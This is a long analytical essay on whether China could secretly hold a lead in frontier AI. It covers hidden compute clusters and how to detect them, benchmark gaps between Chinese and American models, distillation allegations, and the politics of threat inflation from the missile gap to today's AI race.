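The suspicion about the Top500 did have a basis. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, said in 2023 that China probably had more of the fastest machines but had stopped submitting their details. In June 2026 a previously unlisted Chinese machine entered the list in first place with 2.2 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That one entry would cut the newspaper's ratio from over 6,000 to about 750. It also shows that China can keep a very large computer off public lists until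 it chooses to disclose it. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might be better evidence of China's wish to look self-sufficient than of its position in AI.

### One secret training run

Suppose Beijing set aside 100,000 H100-equivalents to train a secret model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 150 times as many as DeepSeek V3 needed. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40% of it, the run would take about five months:

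100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

The 40% figure is slightly generous. The 18% calculated earlier for V3 is relative to the chips' 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak, so it corresponds to about 36% of the 16-bit peak. At 36%, the run would take about 160 days. Two of the four proposed international limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list would prohibit a run of this size, while the other two, at 10²⁷, would allow it.

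The cluster would need roughly 150 megawatts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and cooling and power losses would plausibly add the rest. Less efficient chips would need more power.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be small compared with China's stock, at about 4% of Zakaria's total, 6% of the chips inside China and 15% of Epoch's median for smuggled ones. The Supermicro scheme alone diverted more than that, if prosecutors are right about its full size. A count that could be off by a million or more in either direction can't rule out a secret cluster of this size.

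But the run would use about 350 million chip-hours over 145 days, and ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimates that Chinese developers use 298 million a year for all their training. On that estimate, a single secret run would more than double China's annual use of compute for training, not counting experiments or failed attempts. Corvino argues that China has enough chips for serving users but is short of the powerful ones that training requires, so the secret project would probably have to take chips from companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek, or use smuggled chips that those companies also want.

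Counting chips in H100-equivalents makes a hidden cluster look easier to build than it would be. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a reply to the Nvidia chief executive's argument that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, warns that a single total is an incomplete measure. The same 100,000 H100-equivalents could be about 40,000 of Nvidia's B200s, 130,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 670,000 H20s. With more chips, builders have to make more connections work, and Nvidia does not repair smuggled clusters.

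### What satellites, power meters and informants can find

Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to go somewhere. For this reason, the cooling equipment is usually what gives a data centre away. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what an observer could see at different sizes:

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What it looks like from outside |
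|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A very large cooling and power installation, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers beside an oddly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

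The secret cluster in the example is ten times larger than the smallest unconcealed facility that satellites reliably find. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

The most obvious way to hide a data centre is to put it underground. Its heat still has to escape, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends infrared imaging to find concealed data centres. A 150-megawatt cluster cooled by evaporating water would need over 5,000 tonnes of water a day, about two Olympic swimming pools. It could release its heat into a river or lake instead, but an infrared sensor might detect the warmer water.

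Electricity use is harder to track from abroad. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or stolen records to find a large, steady load on the Chinese grid, and even then, smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. A military programme could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible.

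China could also spread the training over many sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would look like ordinary buildings, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the growing success of decentralised training makes such clusters harder to find by inspection. Moving data between distant sites slows training, though developers are getting better at working around this. Every additional site also needs staff, contractors and fast data links, so more people could reveal the programme. Whistleblowers and records of who handled each chip could still expose a scattered programme that satellites miss.

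Tracking works best for chips that nobody has sold yet. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so following each new chip from the factory is feasible. Tracking would not cover chips that smugglers have already delivered, and tracking the chips China makes itself would require its cooperation.

That leaves informants, like the defector who exposed Biopreparat. Building and running a 100,000-chip cluster would take construction crews, electricians, chip suppliers and some of the few people in China who can train a frontier model, and any of them could reveal it.

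### The case of Beijing Military City

The most specific public suggestion of a secret Chinese AI site concerns a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, mentioned in half a sentence that China might be considering it for a giant data centre aimed at artificial general intelligence. Joseph Webster, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, developed the idea in his newsletter. There, Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, argued that:

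1. The site covers about 1,500 acres, far more than the 92 acres he gives for a campus that Meta plans in Louisiana.
2. It shows signs of underground construction, which satellites cannot see into.
3. A military headquarters explains heavy security without drawing attention to computers.
4. A nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat.

He also wrote that he had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, though he called his search preliminary and non-specialist. He added that a government committed to a secret programme would conceal the evidence. This is true, but Team B reasoned the same way about Soviet submarine detection, and the argument applies equally well to every guarded building in China.

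Webster's points mostly show that the site could hold a data centre. Its size is weak evidence that it does, because at 2,000 square metres per 10,000 H100s the cluster in the example would fit on about five acres. Underground rooms would also be expected in a command bunker, which is what American officials think the site is. Taiwan News, summarising the Financial Times report that revealed the site, quotes a former American intelligence official who expected it to replace China's existing wartime command centre. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite images, saw signs of several possible underground facilities but said a fuller assessment needed more information.

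Signs that the site is a data centre rather than a bunker would include a power supply of 100 megawatts or more, cooling far beyond what a headquarters needs, deliveries of tens of thousands of AI chips and the arrival of experienced AI engineers. Nobody has publicly reported any of these there. The site also seems an odd choice for secrecy, since American intelligence officials were already studying photographs of it. Military cover hides what a building is for, but it also gives foreign analysts a reason to keep watching it.

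Despite his suspicion, Webster did not argue for racing. In the War on the Rocks article, he found little public evidence that the Chinese state was making an emergency effort to build artificial general intelligence, and noted that many of its AI data centres were reportedly unused. He recommended that the United States plan for a long competition and stay ready to speed up if the evidence changed.

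## Whether a hidden lead in models is plausible

China could spare the chips for one large secret training run, but its released models are about half a year behind the best American ones, so a secret project would have to make up that gap before it gained a hidden lead. The developer might have a secret cluster, a research method unknown elsewhere, or newer models than the ones it releases, and each of these advantages can be roughly estimated in months.

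### How wide the visible gap is

The size of the gap in months depends on the tests and on which American model counts as a match for the Chinese one.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 that August. Kimi was five months behind if Gemini is the match, and more than eight if GPT-5 is. Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which is wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

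CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On three maths contests V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it can't have picked them after seeing which made DeepSeek look bad.

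CAISI combines the tests by estimating each model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models only on hacking ability. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), matched American models four months older on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI did little to tune the open models for its tests, so they may be slightly better than their results suggest. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the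 largest jumps AISI has seen. A company that took four months to match Claude Opus 4.6 could need much longer to match those two models.

The same Chinese model also did better on hacking than overall in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | Chinese model | American match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
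| CAISI, all fields | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

The strongest evidence for a smaller gap is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, which beat the leading American models at front-end coding. Axios summed up the general reaction in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

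A week after the release, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved breaking into browser software. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six. Four months seems a fair lower limit for the visible gap.

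### How long a finished model can stay hidden

The United States has the best-known examples of deployment lag:

- OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later.
- OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch's table, which is almost four months.
- AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, but Anthropic's public flagship was the weaker Opus 4.8 until Fable 5 arrived in June.

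Only GPT-4 was really hidden, since the companies announced o3 and Mythos. But the figures for those two leave out however long the companies had the models before anyone outside heard of them. A range of two to seven months looks reasonable.

The best public Chinese model is about six and a half months behind the best public American one. If Chinese companies held models back for four months, their best unreleased model would be about two and a half months behind the best public American one. But if American companies also held theirs back for four months, the gap between the two countries' best unreleased models would still be about six and a half months. To lead in secret, China would have to hold its models back for over six and a half months longer than America does.

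The evidence suggests that China's lag is shorter. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, nearly every leading Chinese developer rushed out a flagship model before the lunar new year in early 2026 because they expected DeepSeek to release V4. DeepSeek stayed quiet. In April, CAISI found V4 eight months behind, so the silence had not been a sign of something extraordinary.

The content of Chinese models also limits how old they can be when released. If DeepSeek had held R1 back for seven months, it would have had a reasoning model about three months before OpenAI announced o1, which seems very unlikely. This argument applies to companies that release models, but not to a military laboratory that never released anything.

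### What a secret cluster or method could add

The secret run described earlier, of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, would be about 86 times as large as Epoch's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It is hard to say how many months of lead that would give. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that took about a hundredth as many. Grok 4 scored 1.6 points higher, or between one and two months of frontier progress. GPT-5 came out two weeks after the Qwen3 model and took about 14 times as much compute. It scored 4.2 points higher than the Qwen3 model, or nearly four months of progress.

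These are rough comparisons between different companies, and Epoch calls its American compute figures speculative. Developers who made especially good use of the extra chips might gain more than four months. Still, the examples suggest that a huge training run doesn't by itself produce a huge lead.

A new method could matter much more. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 13 points higher on Epoch's index than the version of GPT-4o released four weeks earlier. That gain came from one change, training the model to reason at length before it answers, and equals about 11 months of progress at the current rate. If a Chinese team discovered something equally important and nobody else did, China could be well ahead.

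But much of China's talent for efficient methods is already visible. GLM-5.3 came close to the leading public American models despite being small, and the simplest explanation, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that Z.ai is very good at its work. Methods used in released models are already part of the visible gap. A method could add to a hidden lead only if its inventors kept it out of every released model and so gave up using it against their competitors.

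Making a breakthrough also takes people and experiments. Qian reports that DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that compute shortages leave Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas. China could still make a breakthrough, but it seems less likely than America to make one first.

### Distillation suggests a follower

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the FBI, NSA and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that since late 2024 these companies had sent millions of requests to models including Claude and GPT and trained their own models on the answers, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.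 They bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called this kind of training, known as distillation, "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

The agencies also said that DeepSeek had used American models to help train V3 and R1. That claim goes well beyond the explanation from DeepSeek's engineers that V3 had picked up some AI-written text from the web. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing has rejected the claims and that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude.

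If the accusations are broadly true, they are evidence against a hidden lead. A company distils a model because that model does something better than the company's own models do. If Chinese companies could use a stronger Chinese model, they would have little reason to pay resellers for answers from Claude and risk losing their accounts.

Distillation also limits how long a company can have been hiding a model, because it can't train on another model's answers before that model exists. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the agencies say Z.ai had copied billions of tokens from it and from Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year. If any of that went into GLM-5.3, which came out in August, Z.ai can't have had the finished model for more than about four months.

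Kimi K3's results fit as well. The Decoder linked its weak hacking scores to the distillation allegations, and the link is plausible. The government testers measured the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions refuse much of this work, so a distiller would have few good answers to copy.

The inference that distillers are followers can fail in several ways, though. The secret model may belong to someone other than the companies that distil, such as a state laboratory that hides its work from Alibaba as carefully as from Washington. A company can also learn from a stronger model and then overtake it in some area with its own training. Finally, the agencies themselves said that distillation reduces the need for compute, electricity and basic research, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, so companies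 could put what they save into something secret. This last possibility deserves the most attention because it means that a company could distil heavily in public while running an ambitious programme in private.

### What concealment would look like

Some developments would make a hidden Chinese lead more likely, but most of them also have ordinary explanations.

Chinese companies might stop publishing their weights or methods. Alibaba has already released its larger Qwen 4 model without publishing the weights, though it may have withheld them so it can charge for the model. Developers in general have become more secretive. According to Fudan University, the average score on an index of how much they disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40.

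Beijing might restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering this. It also describes a hypothetical "black box" future in which the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos stays inside companies and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of it. However, Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech that July.

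Limits on researchers' travel would fit a secret programme, but also a government trying to stop its researchers from leaving. According to Qian, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Stronger evidence of a secret programme would be well-known researchers from several companies going quiet at once, especially if their companies' chips disappeared from public services at the same time. That would suggest the state was consolidating the work in one place.

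A drop in releases is especially hard to interpret. If Beijing started hiding its best models, testers would see only the older ones, and the visible gap would grow just as a hidden lead became possible. The visible gap seemed to grow in late 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that American companies had made their models harder to distil. In June Jie Tang, one of Zhipu's founders, said that China would have a model on par with Mythos by the end of the year, and in December 80,000 Hours still expected one "within months". If no such model is released, outsiders can't tell whether China missed Tang's deadline or met it in secret.

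Demand for American models could help show whether a company that releases late is hiding a lead or is short of chips. A company short of chips would keep trying to distil Claude and GPT. If it stopped trying while access was still possible, that would be a much better reason to worry than a late release.

### The largest lead the evidence allows

ChinaTalk's two-month adjustment for unreleased models fits an assumption that American companies hold models back for about three months and Chinese ones for about one. The table below uses those figures as a best guess, and then takes the end of each Chinese range that is worst for the United States:

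| Quantity | Best guess | Worst plausible figure |
|---|---|---|
| Visible gap | 6.5 months | 4 months |
| Time China holds models back | 1 month | 7 months |
| Gain from a secret cluster | 0 months | 4 months |
| China against the best public American model | 5.5 months behind | 7 months ahead |
| China against the best unreleased American model | 8.5 months behind | 4 months ahead |

Adding up worst-case figures usually exaggerates a threat, as it did when the three analysts each added 30%. It is more reasonable to combine the cluster and the held-back model, because a state that trained a model in secret would also withhold it. The small visible gap is unrelated to either. Using 6.5 months for that gap instead of 4 cuts the two possible leads to 4.5 months and 1.5 months.

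On current evidence, China's hidden lead could therefore be at most about seven months over public American models and four months over unreleased ones. These figures assume that China progresses about as fast as America, that a secret training run adds no more than four months, and that no Chinese team is hiding a breakthrough in methods. A breakthrough as large as the one behind o1 would add about 11 months to both figures, but there is no public evidence of one.

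## Who gains from exaggerating a rival's strength

Many of the people who warn about Chinese AI would gain money, votes or freedom from regulation if listeners believed China had a large hidden lead. They may still be right, and some of them know far more than their critics do, so outsiders have to allow for their interests without ignoring what they know.

### What counts as threat inflation

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". It is hard to know what a disinterested analyst would say. They also explain how *realists*, scholars who explain foreign policy by each state's need to protect itself, reply that leaders who cannot see a rival's plans naturally attend to the worst case, and that what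 looks like inflation in hindsight is usually an honest disagreement about probabilities.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four signs that distinguish inflation from ordinary caution:

1. The speaker's claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. The speaker assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
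3. The speaker applies a lower standard of proof to evidence of danger than to evidence against it.
4. The argument is circular. American officials, for instance, cited Iraq's hostile intentions as evidence of its weapons, and the weapons as evidence of its intentions.

Kaufmann thinks the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq showed all four signs of threat inflation. The second sign, a pattern of worst-case claims across loosely related questions, seems the most useful for AI, because an honest analyst who is unsure about a rival's chips, methods and engineers would probably underestimate some of them.

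### Why exaggeration works

The people who describe a threat often control the evidence for it. In October 2002 the White House released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq and kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were not for nuclear use. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion. According to Kaufmann, more than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2002, and none questioned the nuclear claims.

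Most listeners cannot check claims about a rival's strength and have little reason to try. Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* explains that this is because a few people get the benefits while the costs are spread across many. In 2022, for example, the Pentagon gave Scale AI a $249 million deal, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is a large sum for one company but about 75 cents per American, so hardly anyone outside the industry had a reason to study what Scale said about China.

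A speaker can also exaggerate without lying by describing a dangerous possibility and leaving out how likely it is. The Cato chapter compares this to warning beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches. For example, it is true that China could hide a cluster of 100,000 chips, but saying only that leaves out that one large training run on it would probably more than double China's annual use of compute for training.

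Software makes checking even harder. Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, notes that engineers can guess the top speed of a foreign tank from their own tanks, but can learn what a hostile program does only by examining its code. They also learn little from counting programs, since copies are free. Lin adds that analysts tend to imagine a flawless attacker against an average defender, which makes evenly matched sides look unequal.

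The penalties for being wrong are also unequal. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is hiding between 0 and 100,000 chips, with every number in that range equally likely. The best guess is 50,000. But if guessing too low hurts the analyst's career nine times as much as guessing too high by the same amount, the safest figure to report is 90,000, which the true number has only a 10% chance of exceeding. In general, if the harm to the analyst per chip is *u* for guessing too low and *o* for guessing too high, the safest figure is the one that has a *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*) chance of being at least as high as the true number. A minister who knew the ratio could work back to 50,000, but one who takes 90,000 as the best guess and then adds a safety margin has counted the same risk twice.

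Researchers disagree about how much of the Iraq error came from analysts protecting themselves. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) suggests that it may have come from analysts' natural tendency to stress the downside of a risk, together with policymakers' preference for stressing this particular one. Kaufmann blames top officials, who in his view had already chosen the policy and picked the intelligence to match. Better analysis would help only if the first explanation is right. Under the second, according to FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), officials who need intelligence to win a public argument press for more certainty than the data allow, and the estimate is then hard to revise.

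### The politics of the missile gap

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force stood to get more missiles if Americans believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles, and the Democrats stood to win the presidency. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann describes how the two reinforced each other, though he says nobody can be sure of either's motives. John F. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's figures to the lower ones Eisenhower's officials gave Congress. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, mentions the excuse that Kennedy had not seen the secret intelligence, but a declassified history from the U.S. Department of Defense notes that the administration had briefed him as the Democratic nominee.

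Part of the missile gap came from comparing the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Pentagon gave Congress the first figure until January 1960, when Defense Secretary Thomas Gates switched to the number the Soviets would probably build. This lowered the estimated threat, though nothing had changed in the Soviet Union.

According to Day, American spy planes could not photograph the whole country, so Air Force analysts responded to the lack of missiles in the photographs by insisting that large numbers could be in the areas the planes had missed. Flights that found nothing could not refute this claim while any area remained unphotographed.

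Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, made the opposite accusation. According to the press report *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says*, he charged that the administration had lowered its figures on Soviet power to save money. He was wrong about the missiles, but a government that wants to spend less has a motive to underestimate a rival.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also gained from the exaggeration. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power".

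### What today's parties say and ask for

People have used the danger from China to ask for very different things. Most of the quotations below come from the Transformer article. The complaint by the Dutch and Japanese makers of chip factory equipment comes from *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025).

| Who | What they said about China | What they asked for | What they stood to gain |
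|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions on facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" | Lighter regulation | Fewer limits on his products |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter export controls | Business for the industry, which supplied many of its members |
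| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | It was spending three times more than America on AI | A bigger Pentagon AI budget | Pentagon contracts |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI" | A bigger Pentagon AI budget | Contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Its global dominance is "the single greatest risk of AI" | No AI safety regulation | Returns on his investments |
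| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | It "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls | Weaker competitors |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | "The free world's very survival is at stake" | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy | Profits for his fund, which invests in chips, energy and data centres |
| Dutch and Japanese toolmakers | Chinese engineers would quickly replace theirs | Permission to keep servicing machines in China | Service revenue |

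Some of these people surely believe what they say, as Transformer acknowledges. Critics of the race story have backers too. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also funded CSET and RAND, which helped shape American thinking on export controls. Transformer discloses these ties.

Zuckerberg's remark is an example of a technique Kaufmann describes, in which a side that is losing an argument introduces a second question that splits its opponents. The senators had called Zuckerberg in over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. A senator who wanted stricter privacy rules might also have wanted America to stay ahead of China, and the remark gave that senator a reason to hesitate. Opponents of pacing can split supporters of AI safety in the same way.

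Supporters and opponents of export controls both have reasons to stress Chinese strength. Amodei, who supports controls, says China would be dangerous if it got the chips, while the companies that want to sell stress how well China could manage without them. Nvidia's chief executive has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which would mean that a ban costs Nvidia sales and achieves little. Toolmakers similarly argue that Chinese engineers could easily replace theirs. They add that their engineers see what happens inside Chinese factories, which a government worried about hidden capability should take seriously. But Goujon and colleagues think the toolmakers' servicing is helping the Chinese manufacturer SMIC improve, and if so, their engineers are not yet so easy to replace.

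Officials and legislators also have incentives to exaggerate a rival's strength. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long tradition in both American parties of persuading through fear, using China and climate change as examples.

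Chinese companies also have reasons to seem strong. Jie Tang's promise that China would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026 was good publicity for Zhipu, the company he co-founded. ChinaTalk reports that the American think tank IAPS expected the same thing by February 2027, so the promise was not absurd. DeepSeek, by contrast, has admitted that a lack of chips holds it back. Admissions of weakness are usually more believable than boasts, although a company short of chips might also make one in the hope that Beijing will help it get more.

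Chinese state media also make the argument from interests. When Amodei proposed pacing, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Some Chinese engineers also fear the American companies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek.

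### Qian on the "but China" arguments

Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people told her that America should extend its lead so that it would be able to slow down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks people instead offer a "but China" bundle of arguments, in which almost any Chinese advantage becomes a reason not to regulate American AI.

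Some of these advantages are inputs to AI development, such as talent. One argument is that talented researchers are returning to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian replies that a few famous returnees do not make a trend. She cites research in which most of a sample of Chinese-origin researchers stayed in America between 2019 and 2025. Chinese-origin researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in America in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. She also cites the small staffs of Chinese laboratories, but this seems weaker evidence, because DeepSeek made R1 with a small team.

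Another argument is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that power cannot replace missing chips, which is enough to answer the argument. She also notes that Chinese industry uses almost two thirds of the electricity and that China produces less per person, though output per person hardly matters here because a data centre needs spare power in one place.

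The claim about data is that Chinese surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese developers data that American developers lack. Qian answers that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that Chinese companies rarely share what they collect, so developers in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, text. Raw data also matters less than it did. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 67% of their compute for *pre-training*, the initial training on huge amounts of text, in early 2024 and would use 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for *post-training*, which teaches a model particular skills with specialised data, would grow from 5% to 55%. Chinese companies still buy much of that specialised data.

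The other arguments are about selling finished models, spreading them through the economy and getting people to use open-weight ones. The reasoning is that China is better at these things, so a slowdown would take away America's one advantage. Qian considers much of this irrelevant to frontier progress and often misleading.

She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. The first mistake goes back at least to 2017, when China's government alarmed American defence circles by announcing that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. She concludes that the problem is mainly psychological, and that unless somebody deals with the anxiety, people will always be able to answer calls to slow down with "get ahead first".

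Her critics have a point about the open-weight models, which are an achievement and not just an ambition. Trivium China says that roughly 70% of the models on Hugging Face that developers have adapted from other models now start from a Chinese one. However, that figure counts models, not users or revenue, and open-weight models are public, so it does not support the idea that China has a hidden strength.

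They also have a point that impressions of a comfortable lead can change quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said that Americans had thought they were pulling further ahead until GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, and that China might be closer to a Mythos-class model than they had believed. Government testers soon found large weaknesses in Kimi K3, but it was reasonable to worry in the meantime.

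The most important objection is that diagnosing anxiety does not answer Amodei's argument that if America slows down by more than its lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake it. This argument requires only that the lead is short, and Qian accepts that China is months behind, not years. It does not depend on the weaker arguments about electricity and data. But she is right that Amodei's preference for the largest possible lead provides no way to tell when the lead is large enough.

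### When interested parties were right

People with something to gain often know the most. A company whose model a rival is copying has records of the copying, and an official with secret intelligence may be unable to show it. Ignoring them all would exclude most of the people with first-hand knowledge. Lin makes the related point that, in cyberattacks, a worst-case view of what an adversary wants may be correct.

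Alexandr Wang's case is a good test because he made two claims that served the same interest. In January 2025 he said Scale AI's tests showed R1 matched or beat the best American models. That claim held up, at least against the models then available to the public, and anyone could repeat the tests. He also said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but no public evidence for this has appeared.

That same month, OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. This suspicion is another test, because OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and had good reason to play down R1. The accusation by three US agencies in September 2026 supports OpenAI, but it is not fully independent confirmation because the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records.

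McKenna reported a third case, in which the speaker played down Chinese strength. On the day technology shares crashed, hedge fund manager Gavin Baker called the $6 million price of R1 wildly misleading. He was right, and quoted DeepSeek's own paper as evidence. He suggested that such a cheap run required hundreds of millions of dollars of earlier research, which is at the high end of later estimates.

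In these few cases, the claims that held up came from the speakers' own tests and records or from a published document, while Wang's failed claim was about the inside of someone else's data centre. A claim's source seems a better guide to its accuracy than the size of the speaker's interest, which was large in nearly every case.

### Four checks on a claim of hidden strength

A reader who hears that a rival is stronger than it looks can ask where the speaker got the information, whether there is a number others can test, what evidence would show the claim to be false, and who gains if people believe it. If someone does gain, the reader should check the other answers more carefully, but the gain doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

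| Claim | Source | Testable number? | What would refute it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles sit in unphotographed areas | Gaps in the photographs | No | Photographs of the whole country | The US Air Force |
| DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s | "My understanding" | A number, but outsiders cannot count the chips | DeepSeek's private records | Companies seeking contracts or tighter controls |
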